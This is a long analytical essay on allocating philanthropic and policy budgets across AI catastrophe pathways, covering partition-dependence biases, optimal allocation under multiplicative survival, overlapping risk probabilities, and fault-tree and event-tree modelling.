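Suppose a foundation divides $100 million equally between two pathways, misuse of AI and loss of control, so each gets $50 million. If the staff replace "misuse" with biological attacks, cyberattacks and political repression, an equal split among the four pathways gives loss of control $25 million and the three kinds of misuse a total of $75 million.

Few funders would ignore their own views completely and divide a budget equally, but even a partial tendency toward equal shares changes how much each pathway gets. Suppose the foundation believes that loss of control deserves 60% of its $100 million budget, but gives that belief only two thirds of the weight in its final decision and gives an equal split across the headings the other third. Loss of control then gets about $57 million when there are two headings and about $48 million when there are four.

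Fox and Clemen found the same partition dependence in probability judgements. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found it when people gave money to beneficiaries, spread consumption over future periods and chose from a menu. In one such task, people dividing money among income groups take need into account, but where the experimenter draws the lines between the groups still has a large influence on how they divide it. Xing and colleagues (2020) found strong effects even when participants saw both ways of drawing the lines, which makes it less likely that people were simply taking the list as a hint about who deserved the money.

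Fox and colleagues found a weaker effect among people with relevant experience and people with stronger preferences, so the list of pathways would probably influence a specialist in AI grants less than a board member who considers the subject once a year. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect in three experiments, with 300 participants in all, in which people chose sweets from several bowls. They don't doubt that partition dependence exists.

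People seem to sort options into groups before they divide a budget, so the layout of a list may matter as well as its length. If "misuse" is one of two main headings and has three subheadings, a funder may give it half the money and then divide that half in three. If the three types of misuse and the other pathway appear in a plain list instead, each may get a quarter.

Dividing a budget equally among pathways is sometimes sensible. A funder who doesn't know which pathway matters most has little reason to favour one, and the first grants in a neglected field may achieve more than later ones. But neither reason justifies changing the shares when the same risk is listed under different headings.

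### Savers and companies

Pension savers also have to divide money among a list of options. Benartzi and Thaler (2001) proposed that many savers split their contributions evenly among the funds their plan offers. Suppose a saver wants half their money in bonds and half in shares, and the plan has one fund of each kind. If the plan adds a second, nearly identical share fund, the saver has no reason to change that balance, but an equal split now puts two thirds of the money in shares.

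Records of more than 570,000 savers with the investment company Vanguard support a narrower version of this idea. Most of the savers split their contributions evenly, but usually among fewer than four funds, regardless of how many the plan offered. The mix of funds on offer had only a marginal effect on how much they put into shares.

If funders behave like these savers, someone who reads Saeri and colleagues' list of 24 AI risks will more likely pick three or four and split the budget evenly among them than give each risk a twenty-fourth. Dividing a danger into several headings would then increase its funding mainly by giving it more chances to be picked.

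People may also apply the even split only to new money. According to *Naïve Buying Diversification and Narrow Framing*, many investors split their purchases equally, but very few hold equally split portfolios. A funder could likewise split each year's grants equally without considering what each field already has. If biosecurity receives $90 million and work on loss of control receives $10 million, an even split of another $20 million would bring them to $100 million and $20 million.

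Companies that own several businesses often use money from their strong divisions to support weak ones. Researchers had blamed this on conflicts between headquarters and the divisions' managers. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) argue that it reflects a more general tendency to allocate money evenly. In *The hand of corporate management in capital allocations*, Bardolet, Lovallo and Rumelt (2010) found no evidence that these subsidies made the businesses that received them profitable more often.

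When a budget is split equally among divisions, it is hard to tell whether the funder prefers evenness or wants to keep division heads from complaining. The same problem arises with government budgets when different agencies are responsible for different AI pathways.

### The best budget for several threats to survival

To judge whether a budget is too even, we need to know what the best budget would be. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked this out for a simple case. Humanity faces several independent risks, any of which would be the end, so it has to survive all of them. The chance of doing so is the product

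S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

For each risk, s is the chance of surviving it if nobody spends more, v is the money spent on it, and a is its *addressability*, the increase in the chance of survival per unit of money spent.

Because the chances of surviving each risk multiply, a small improvement in one can raise the overall chance more than a large improvement in another. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. A project that raises the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%. A project that raises the 40% to 80% gives 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. The first project adds only 5 percentage points, but it multiplies the overall chance by 2.25, while the second doubles it.

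In general, the best budget depends on the ratio s/a for each risk, which Elga and colleagues call its "complacency". A low ratio means that we are unlikely to survive the risk, that money does a lot to reduce it, or both. The funder should spend on the risk with the lowest ratio first. Spending raises the chance of surviving that risk, and so raises its ratio. Once it matches the next lowest, the funder should spend on both, and so on until the money runs out. If k risks end up with funding from a total budget T, each of them gets

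v = T/k + (average ratio of the k risks − its own ratio)

An equal split, T/k, is therefore right only when the funded risks have the same ratio. An invented example with $100 million shows how far the best budget can be from that:

| Risk | Chance of surviving it now | Chance if it got the whole budget | Ratio s/a | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 1.25 | $87.5 million |
| B | 60% | 90% | 2 | $12.5 million |
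| C | 90% | 95% | 18 | Nothing |

The chance of surviving all three is 27% with no spending, 41% with an equal split and 49% with the best budget.

### Two experiments with $100 million

In November 2023, Elga and colleagues tested how people handle such problems. They recruited 1,199 Americans online, of whom 783 finished and passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organisation working to reduce existential risk and, in each of six problems, divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters. The instructions stated the chance of each disaster and how much funding would reduce it.

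The researchers measured evenness by *entropy*, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best budgets averaged 0.83, and the participants' averaged 1.03. This comparison appears to use the average budget for each problem. Averaging the budgets of people who backed different risks can make the split look more even, so individuals may have divided their budgets less evenly than the figure suggests.

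Participants rightly gave more to the more addressable risks, meaning those that money could reduce more, but they gave too little weight to the chance of surviving each risk. Elga and colleagues fitted a formula to the budgets, with one weight for addressability and one for the chance of survival. If both weights were zero, the formula would give each risk an equal share. Participants' weight on addressability was about 80% of what the best budgets required, but their weight on survival was only about 27%.

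The second experiment, in January 2024, tested whether a clearer description would help. It used the same problems with 1,289 new participants who passed the check, bringing the total to 2,072. One group read how much the money would raise the chance of *avoiding* each disaster. The other group also saw the number by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, such as 2.25 or 2 in the example above. Someone who knows that number can rank the risks correctly without further calculation.

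Neither description helped. The correlation between participants' average budgets and the best budgets was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.52 in both groups of the second. About 59% of the people who saw the multiplying numbers failed the attention check, compared with roughly a third of the others, so the extra number probably confused many of those who saw it.

Elga and colleagues also report that the average share was the same under every description, but this is uninformative because three shares of one budget always average a third. The three sets of budgets were highly correlated with one another, at 0.83 or more, which is better evidence that the wording made little difference.

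### What changes when the risks are small

The experiment's problems used random survival chances between 1% and 99%, so many of the disasters were very likely. People usually estimate the probability of each AI pathway at a few per cent. The chance of surviving each one is therefore close to 100%, and the ratio depends almost entirely on how much money can reduce the risk.

Suppose a biological catastrophe has a 2% chance and loss of control has a 5% chance. A funder's whole budget could cut the first to 1% or the second to 2%. If the two risks are independent, the total risk under different budgets is:

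| Budget | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 6.9% |
| Everything on loss of control | 4.0% |
| Half on each | 4.9% |
| Equal thirds, with the biological risk listed under two headings | 5.3% |

The best budget puts everything on loss of control, because each dollar removes three times as much risk there. Splitting the biological heading in two makes dividing the budget equally among the headings even worse.

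That conclusion depends on linear returns, meaning that the last dollar spent on a pathway achieves as much as the first. Elga and colleagues assume this but call it unrealistic in most cases. If the best projects on a pathway get their money first, later grants there achieve less, and spreading the budget makes more sense. The experiment therefore shows that people didn't make good use of the numbers they were given, but it doesn't show that real funders spread their money too thinly.

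The participants were also members of the public dividing hypothetical money among disasters with no names or details. The researchers want to repeat the work with policymakers before recommending how societies should spend. Their rule also assumes that risks are independent, but AI pathways often share causes, which changes the best budget.

### Fixing the worst danger first

Other experiments have found that people pay too much attention to the most severe risk. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine of them, with 3,653 participants, on goals that require two independent things to go right. If one has a 20% chance and the other 40%, either raising the 20% to 35% or raising the 40% to 70% would increase the overall chance from 8% to 14%. The two improvements are equally good, but most people preferred to improve the less likely one.

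In the first experiment, 252 participants could improve their odds of winning a small cash bonus by typing "ab" over and over. They agreed to do so 59% of the time when it would raise the chance of meeting the less likely requirement, and 49% of the time when it would raise the chance of meeting the more likely one. The preference persisted when improving the more likely requirement was worth slightly more, and it shrank but did not disappear when participants saw the resulting overall chance.

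The effect was strongest among 67 managers, who imagined a company that needed both sensors and navigation software to finish a part for a self-driving car. Helping either team would have raised the chance of success by about the same amount, but 87% chose to help the team that was less likely to finish. People also favored the weaker requirement when they had to accept a cut, with 59% letting the stronger one get worse.

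Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers with this habit may spend too little on threats that look less severe but are easier to reduce. They count pandemics, nuclear conflict and misaligned AI among the threats that humanity must survive together.

These results seem to conflict with those of Elga and colleagues, whose participants paid too little attention to how bad each risk was. One explanation is that dividing a budget among three risks lets people compromise by giving something to each, whereas choosing a single improvement forces them to decide what matters most. The inattentive participants whom Lewis and colleagues left out of their main analysis also help explain the difference. Many of them preferred whichever improvement added more percentage points, and Elga's participants likewise followed the size of the improvement more closely than the chance of survival.

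Splitting a pathway can raise or lower its share of the budget, depending on which of the two habits a funder follows. Suppose loss of control has a 5% chance and misuse 4%, and a new list divides loss of control into a sudden form at 3% and a gradual form at 2%. A funder who leans towards equal shares will now give loss of control two thirds of the money instead of half. A funder who tackles the worst entry first will switch from loss of control to misuse. Funders probably lean towards equal shares when filling in a budget table and tackle the worst entry first when naming a top priority.

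### How funders have tied money to probabilities

Some funders have stated publicly that their spending depends on the probability of one particular pathway. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency company FTX, offered prizes for work that changed its estimates. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, wrote that better answers could change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". The fund published its estimates and the changes that would win a $500,000 prize:

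| Proposition | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

Anyone who moved the first estimate below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The estimates were Beckstead's own and not necessarily the whole team's. FTX soon filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive the money.

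The fund described two dangers, loss of control and the concentration of power among a few people, but set thresholds only for loss of control. So someone who showed that concentration of power was much more likely than the fund believed could not win one of the large threshold prizes.

The thresholds were also close enough to the 15% estimate that a change of method might move it past one of them. The estimate would have had to fall by slightly more than half or rise to about 2.3 times its size. A change of wording had nearly that large an effect in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median was twice as high when the question specified loss of control.

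Alex Bates' entry for the prize, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a clearer example. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Their average direct estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 23.2%. Multiplying their average answers for Carlsmith-style steps gave 18.7%. Bates then accounted for the full spread of answers at each step, where a single very low value makes the whole chain unlikely, and got 1.6%. The first two figures fall between the fund's thresholds, while the third is below even the 3% threshold for the largest prize.

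A funder who wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible should probably look at the average, because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the risk is high. Bates, however, thought the average was a poor guide to strategy and advised funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. He also separated loss of control from misuse because the two require "radically different strategies for funding decisions".

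Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. It also had a question about loss of control, but it set no thresholds. The judges gave two thirds of the weight to ideas that changed their beliefs and one third to ideas that clarified the concepts. Staff on the panel gave estimates from about 5% to about 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

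Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 submissions. Bates won one of the third prizes. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters judged extinction from AI very unlikely. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI.

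Neither announcement included a formula for turning a probability into a budget. The rule from Elga and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the probability should matter. Suppose the risk from loss of control is 35% instead of 7%, the full distance between the Future Fund's thresholds. The chance of surviving it falls from 93% to 65%. If a grant removes the same number of percentage points in both cases, it is only 1.4 times as valuable at 35%. If it removes the same *fraction* of the risk, it removes five times as many points at 35% and is about seven times as valuable. A funder therefore needs to know both how large a risk is and how its grants reduce it.

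Funders' programme headings are also a partition. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's website listed four areas under global catastrophic risks: biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, forecasting, capacity building, and potential risks from advanced AI. An equal split would give AI 25%, or 40% if misuse and loss of control had separate headings. This is a hypothetical calculation, and doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy splits its money evenly. The headings also overlap, since a grant to stop terrorists from designing a pathogen with AI could count as either biosecurity or AI risk.

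## How should overlapping pathways be added up?

Closing one pathway often reduces the total risk by less than that pathway's probability, because another pathway might cause a catastrophe anyway. Adding up the pathways' probabilities counts these overlapping cases more than once, so a funder who relies on the sum will overestimate both the total risk and the benefit of closing any one pathway.

Suppose AI has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 through misuse, a 5% chance through loss of control, and a 4% chance through a war that AI makes far deadlier. These probabilities sum to 15%, but the total risk could be as low as 6%, depending on how the pathways overlap.

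### Three ways to overlap

Two pathways can both occur without affecting each other. Terrorists might release an engineered virus in the same decade as a company loses control of a powerful AI system. If either event alone would be catastrophic, preventing only one would still leave a catastrophe.

One pathway can also lead to another. Chin gives the example of automation that causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. Similarly, thieves might steal an AI system to use as a weapon, strip out its safeguards and then lose control of it. Someone listing pathways could reasonably count that single disaster under both misuse and loss of control.

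Pathways can also share a cause. A race between developers might lead companies to spend less on testing and security, making both loss of control and theft more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competition often works through other pathways and is not a separate starting point for disaster. Listing "competition" beside "misuse" and "loss of control" therefore probably counts some of the same risk twice.

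### The formula and the bounds

For two events, the probability that at least one happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in the *Fault Tree Handbook* they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the version for three:

total = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − (p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃) + p₁₂₃

Here p₁ is the probability of the first event, p₁₂ is the probability that the first and second both happen, and p₁₂₃ is the probability that all three do.

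Mathematicians call this *inclusion–exclusion*. The sum counts cases with exactly two events twice, so the formula subtracts the overlap of each pair. This removes the cases with all three events entirely, so the last term adds them back. With more events, the signs keep alternating.

Suppose that misuse and loss of control coincide with a probability of 3%, misuse and war with 2%, loss of control and war with 2%, and all three with 1%. The total risk is then 6 + 5 + 4 − 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 9%. It may help to picture 100 equally likely futures:

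| Pathways that would cause a catastrophe | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Misuse only | 2 |
| Loss of control only | 1 |
| War only | 1 |
| Misuse and loss of control | 2 |
| Misuse and war | 1 |
| Loss of control and war | 1 |
| All three | 1 |
| None | 91 |

Even if we don't know how much the pathways overlap, the total probability must be at least that of the most probable pathway and at most the sum of all the pathways' probabilities, capped at 100%.

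| How the pathways relate | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No two ever coincide | 15% |
| Independent | 14.3% |
| Overlaps as in the 100 futures above | 9% |
| Fully nested, so that a less likely pathway occurs only in futures where the likelier ones do | 6% |

If the pathways are independent, the total risk is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each pathway: 1 − 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 14.3%. Someone who knew how often each pair of pathways overlaps, but not how often all three do, could still narrow the total to between 8% and 10%.

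Engineers often use the plain sum anyway. Vesely and colleagues call this the "rare event approximation" and say it is within about 10% of the true value when each event has a probability below 0.1. All three invented pathways meet that condition, and if they were independent, the 15% sum would be only 5% higher than the true value. But with the overlaps above, it is two thirds higher than the true 9%. The approximation suits rare faults that seldom coincide, and AI pathways probably don't fit that description because they share developers, hardware and political pressures.

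The full formula quickly becomes impractical as pathways are added, requiring seven probabilities for three pathways, 63 for six and almost 17 million for 24. No panel of experts could judge that many, so analysts have to simplify how they treat the overlap.

Expected losses are easier to add than probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki show that the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses in each area, whether or not the areas are independent. However, no loss can be counted twice, and each figure has to allow for the effects of the other disasters. These conditions rarely hold for catastrophes with large death tolls, because someone who dies in a pandemic can't also die in a war.

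### What closing a pathway buys

Suppose a programme could make one pathway impossible without changing the probability of the others. In the 100 futures, it prevents only the catastrophes that no other pathway would have caused:

| Pathways closed | Risk that remains | Points removed | Sum of the closed pathways' probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 7% | 2 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 8% | 1 | 5 |
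| War | 8% | 1 | 4 |
| Misuse and loss of control | 4% | 5 | 11 |
| All three | 0% | 9 | 15 |

A programme that closes the misuse pathway could truthfully claim to prevent every catastrophe caused by misuse, but it would lower the total risk by 2 percentage points, not 6. If the pathways were independent, it would lower the total by about 5.5 points. The claim that it "removes a 6% risk" is therefore nearly right for independent pathways but three times too high for these overlapping ones. From the three separate probabilities alone, we could conclude only that the programme would lower the total by between 0 and 6 points.

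Closing both misuse and loss of control removes 5 points, whereas closing only misuse removes 2 and closing only loss of control removes 1. Each programme is worth more once the other has succeeded, because fewer ways remain for the catastrophe to happen. Suppose each programme costs $10 million and a funder wants at least 2.5 points for every $10 million. The funder would reject both programmes if they applied separately, but the pair would meet the standard by removing 5 points for $20 million.

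These figures assume that where two pathways coincide, either alone would be enough to cause a disaster. If one pathway instead leads into the other, closing either one removes more risk, though the total risk is the same. Suppose that in each of the two futures with both misuse and loss of control, there is a single disaster in which thieves steal a system and then lose control of it. Stopping either the theft or the loss of control would prevent that disaster. Closing misuse now removes 4 points, closing loss of control removes 3, and closing both still removes 5. Adding up the separate benefits of the two programmes therefore overstates their combined effect, whereas before it understated it.

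A shared cause changes the calculation again. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a reckless race between developers and, for simplicity, that no catastrophe can happen without one. If the race happens, the probability of a catastrophe is 60% from misuse, 50% from loss of control and 40% from war, independently of one another. The pathways still have probabilities of 6%, 5% and 4%, and the total is 10% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 8.8%, almost the same as before. Eliminating the misuse pathway reduces the total by 1.8 percentage points, while halving the chance of a race reduces it by 4.4.

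A funder therefore needs to know why pathways overlap as well as how much. Two experts could agree on every number in the table of 100 futures and still disagree about whether to spend money on stopping thieves or slowing a race.

### Fault trees

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the main tools for this kind of problem to nuclear and aerospace engineering. It identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

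A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works back through its causes. An OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough, like the entries in an any-of list, while an AND gate joins causes that must all be present, like the steps in an all-of chain. The analyst then reduces the tree to its *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic failures that cause the top event. Vesely and colleagues' example tree for a pressure tank has 29 minimal cut sets, made up of five single failures and 24 pairs.

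The invented race has three cut sets:

- a race and a successful misuser
- a race and a system that escapes control
- a race and a war

The race is in all three pathways, so it is the best target. Reducing the tree to "a race, and at least one of the other three events" also keeps the analyst from counting the race three times.

The handbook measures how important a basic failure is by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets that contain it and dividing by the probability of the top event, which is usually calculated as the sum for all the cut sets. By this measure, the misuser's importance is 6/15, or 40%, but stopping every misuser would remove only 1.8 of the 8.8 points, or about 20%. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores the chance of several cut sets occurring together. This omission matters little for a well-built reactor, but it could badly mislead an AI funder.

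Engineers also look for *common-cause failures*, in which one cause produces several failures. For instance, an operator might miscalibrate every sensor in a plant. The handbook suggests labelling each component by categories such as manufacturer, location and energy source, then looking for cut sets whose components all share a label. For AI, useful labels might include the developer, the cloud provider and the underlying model. If a company uses copies of one model to do a task and to monitor the work, a single flaw could cause both to fail.

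Assuming independence overstates the combined risk from pathways that tend to occur together, but it understates the chance that safeguards with a shared cause of failure will all fail. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If each still fails 10% of the time but a shared cause disables all three 2% of the time, all three fail about 2% of the time, 20 times as often. Vesely and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the true probability of a cut set (a combination of failures that together cause the accident) with two or more failures may be much higher than the calculated one.

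A fault tree includes only the failures someone thought of, and people shown a tree tend to underestimate the risk of whatever it leaves out. Jackson and colleagues consider this a serious limitation for AI. Engineers can mostly specify in advance how a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

### Event trees and conditional probabilities

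An event tree runs in the other direction, starting from an initiating event, such as the theft of an AI system, and branching each time something either happens or doesn't. Every complete path is a different future, so the analyst can add up the probabilities of the paths that end in catastrophe without counting anything twice.

The same method works for a list of pathways. An expert first judges the probability of a catastrophe from misuse (6%), then from loss of control, assuming misuse has not caused one, and then from war, assuming neither has. In the 100 futures, loss of control causes a catastrophe in 2 of the 94 without a misuse catastrophe, or 2.1%, and war causes one in 1 of the remaining 92, or 1.1%. The total is 1 − 0.94 × 0.979 × 0.989 = 9%. Inclusion–exclusion gives the same total but needs seven judgements instead of three.

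This method doesn't assume independence, but it relies on the expert applying each condition. If they forget the conditions and answer 6%, 5% and 4%, the result is 14.3%, the same as if they had assumed independence. With overlapping pathways, this mistake makes the estimate too high. Carlsmith's critics raised much the same worry about chains of steps, where forgetting a condition tends to make the final estimate too low.

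Nuclear engineers use fault trees and event trees together, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes. *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) explains that fault trees are best for identifying and simplifying the ways a system can fail, while event trees, at least in theory, handle sequences in time better. For AI, an event tree could follow a stolen system from theft to catastrophe, and a fault tree at each branch could show why the safeguard there might fail.

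*Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows connect events that affect one another's probabilities, are a more flexible option. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) considers them well suited to complex causal chains and to updating estimates as evidence arrives. They can also require far fewer judgements. Inclusion–exclusion needs 63 probabilities for six pathways, whereas a network in which the six share one cause needs 13, one for the cause and two for each pathway (with and without that cause). The smaller number is enough only if the pathways are independent once we know whether the shared cause is present, which they would not be if one also led into another.

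Jackson and colleagues favour representing dependence explicitly and criticise some cybersecurity models for treating related factors as independent. But they concede that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them. A small network that includes one or two major shared causes is probably a better use of experts' time than a detailed one full of guesses.

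### Categories that can't overlap

Another solution is to define the categories so that every catastrophe belongs to exactly one. The categories' probabilities then add up to the total probability of catastrophe.

Analysts can sort catastrophes by first cause. A stolen system that later escapes control would count as misuse, because the theft came first. Analysts then need a firm rule about how far back to look, since the theft may itself have resulted from a race. The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers took a similar approach when it counted misuse in an AI-enabled war only as war.

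Analysts can also sort by outcome, but the outcomes need to be exclusive too. Sienicki and Sienicki's three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) can overlap, so they can't simply be added up. One remedy would be to count each future only under the worst endpoint it reaches. Sienicki and Sienicki use a different split, between existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't:

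P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

If the chance of catastrophe is 9%, the chance that it becomes permanent is 20%, and the chance of gradually losing control without any catastrophe is 1%, the formula gives (9% × 20%) + 1% = 2.8%. This doesn't assume independence. But someone who gave humanity a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints after a catastrophe could not multiply these to get a 73% chance of avoiding all three, because the endpoints may not be independent. The chance could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

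Exclusive categories make the total easy to calculate, but they make it harder to see the value of closing a pathway. If an analyst assigns overlapping futures to misuse first, then loss of control, then war, misuse gets 6 points, loss of control 2 and war 1. In the reverse order, war gets 4 points, loss of control 3 and misuse 2. Both lists add up to 9%, but neither share is misuse's "true" contribution. A reader who saw only the first list would expect closing misuse to remove 6 points, but it would remove only 2.

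The residual category should also be worded as "a catastrophe that none of the named pathways would have caused", because experts could take "other ways" to include futures that the list already covers. It helps to have only one residual category for the whole list, because small overestimates in several would add up.

### What the AI models assume

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for one pathway, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then causes a global catastrophe. At the top, an AND gate joins six conditions:

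- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting dangerously.

Further down, OR gates list alternatives, often including a catch-all such as "other failure". Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, so they don't assume that the conditions are independent. Giving each of the six conditions its own probability and multiplying them would assume independence, but in the model one factor can affect several conditions. For example, if the AI improves very quickly, people have no time to intervene, which undermines both containment and any attempt to train the AI towards safe goals as it improves.

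Suppose improvement is equally likely to be fast or slow. Containment and goal safety each have a 90% chance of failing if it is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each therefore has a 60% chance of failing overall, and multiplying these gives a 36% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 45%, the average of the 81% chance that both fail if improvement is fast and the 9% chance if it is slow.

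Barrett and Baum also add measures that could reduce the risk, with arrows to the events each would affect. One measure can affect many events, as with encouraging safety research, which affects 30 points in the model. This is a sensible way to represent programmes that work on several pathways at once. Budgeting for each pathway separately would miss the benefits of such programmes.

Their most unusual feature is a gate labelled "AND/OR?", for places where nobody knows how the parts combine. For example, making an AI's goals safe either before or during self-improvement may be enough, or both may be necessary. If the measures at each stage independently have a 30% probability of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 9% if either stage is enough and 51% if both are necessary. Cappelen and colleagues disagree with Soares in the same way about survival as a whole. Here, how the measures combine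 matters far more than the exact value of the 30%.

The model covers neither misuse nor gradual loss of control, and Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of analysis that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone adding its result to figures for other pathways would first have to check that all the figures use the same definition of catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki cover more pathways, with separate schematic scores for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition. They state that the pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor independent, and represent their combination by an unspecified function. They don't calculate a total, because that would require compatible scores and an explicit treatment of overlap. This leaves readers without a way to compare the pathways.

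An online tool from 2026 calculates a total by using categories that don't overlap. People enter probabilities into a tree that first separates futures in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from those in which it doesn't. Later branches cover whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several and, if it comes from one, whether that AI understands the danger it is causing and whether it expects the harm. For example, someone who puts 60% on one dominant AI, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 40% on several, with a 15% chance, gets a total of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%.

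This calculation averages over kinds of future, so it doesn't assume independence. Adding forks doesn't push the answer towards zero, as adding steps to a chain can. But futures in which one AI and several others are all dangerous have to go on one side of the fork, so we can't use the tree to work out how much safer we would be if someone dealt with the single AI. The tool also lets people enter a range for each probability, and its recommended setting treats these uncertainties as independent. That probably makes the final range too narrow, because someone who is too optimistic about one kind of AI is likely to be too optimistic about the others.

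### Why the Delphi figures have no total

The Delphi study of 24 AI risks gives a probability for each risk but doesn't model how the risks are related. The 18 risks that experts put at 10% or more add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. But Saeri and colleagues did not assess the joint probability, and their categories overlap in all three ways described above.

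Their list came from an earlier review that placed each documented risk in its most relevant category but did not make the categories mutually exclusive. "Dangerous capabilities" (21.5%) covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident, so it includes much of "weapons and cyberattacks" (21%). Their combined probability could be anywhere from 21.5%, if one contains the other, to 42.5%, if they never occur together. Saeri and colleagues define "competitive dynamics" (16.6%), the race between developers or states, partly by its tendency to make the release of unsafe systems more likely. It is a shared cause of other risks on the list, so adding it to them is like adding the invented race to the three pathways it leads to.

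The benefits of mitigation can't be added up either. With "pragmatic mitigations", the estimate fell by about 10 points each for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. Together, the mitigations may remove less than 37 points of risk, because one measure, such as testing systems before release, could account for part of all four reductions.

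The published averages can't be used to work out how much the pathways overlap. Each expert rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, so the averages come from different groups of people.

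## How should pathways be presented to people who must decide?

People deciding about a risk need to see the total first, then the pathways, how they overlap, and how each available plan would change the total. Researchers have tested some of this advice, mostly outside AI. The rest is inferred from what they know about judgement, and aids that sound reasonable often fail when tested. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) urge intelligence agencies to stop assuming that an imperfect technique is better than none, and to test techniques in rigorous experiments before using them.

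### The total, before and after

An analyst can ask experts to estimate the total risk before they judge the pathways, so that the list of pathways doesn't influence the estimate, or afterwards, so that they can include anything the list reminded them of. The analyst can also ask both times.

Hill's study of search planners shows why it is worth doing both. The planners' figures for the parts added up to far more than their figure for the whole, both before and after. An official who received only one of those figures would not have known that the planners' judgements conflicted, but an analyst who has all of them can ask about the gap. An expert who had forgotten a route has a reason to raise the total, but one who can't explain the gap should settle on a single number. No published study appears to have compared the two orders for AI catastrophe.

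The total should probably come first on the page that officials read. Otherwise readers may dismiss a series of very small risks before they reach the sum, though this is an inference from research on insurance. The dashboard described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) shows total catastrophic risk together with AI, biological and cyber risks. This is the right idea, although the narrower categories are not parts of the total.

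### Describing safety as fully as danger

If a briefing describes five routes to disaster and sums up every other future as "no catastrophe", readers will have much more to think about on the side of disaster. Describing the safe outcomes too should bring their estimate of the risk back down, although the evidence for this, from Kramer's dissertation and the AI Impacts survey, is indirect.

Lists of equal length aren't necessarily fair, since an author can list five convincing disasters and five weak safeguards. A better approach is to have people on each side write their own list. That seems feasible because, in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

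If the answer sheet has five boxes for disasters and five for safe futures, people who tend to spread probability evenly across the boxes will move towards a 50% chance of disaster. It is probably safer to describe the outcomes in the text and ask for a single probability of disaster.

### Room for what nobody has listed

Every list needs a residual category, though people usually put too little probability there.

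*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Imagining a new scenario moves it from the third group to the second without making the world more dangerous.

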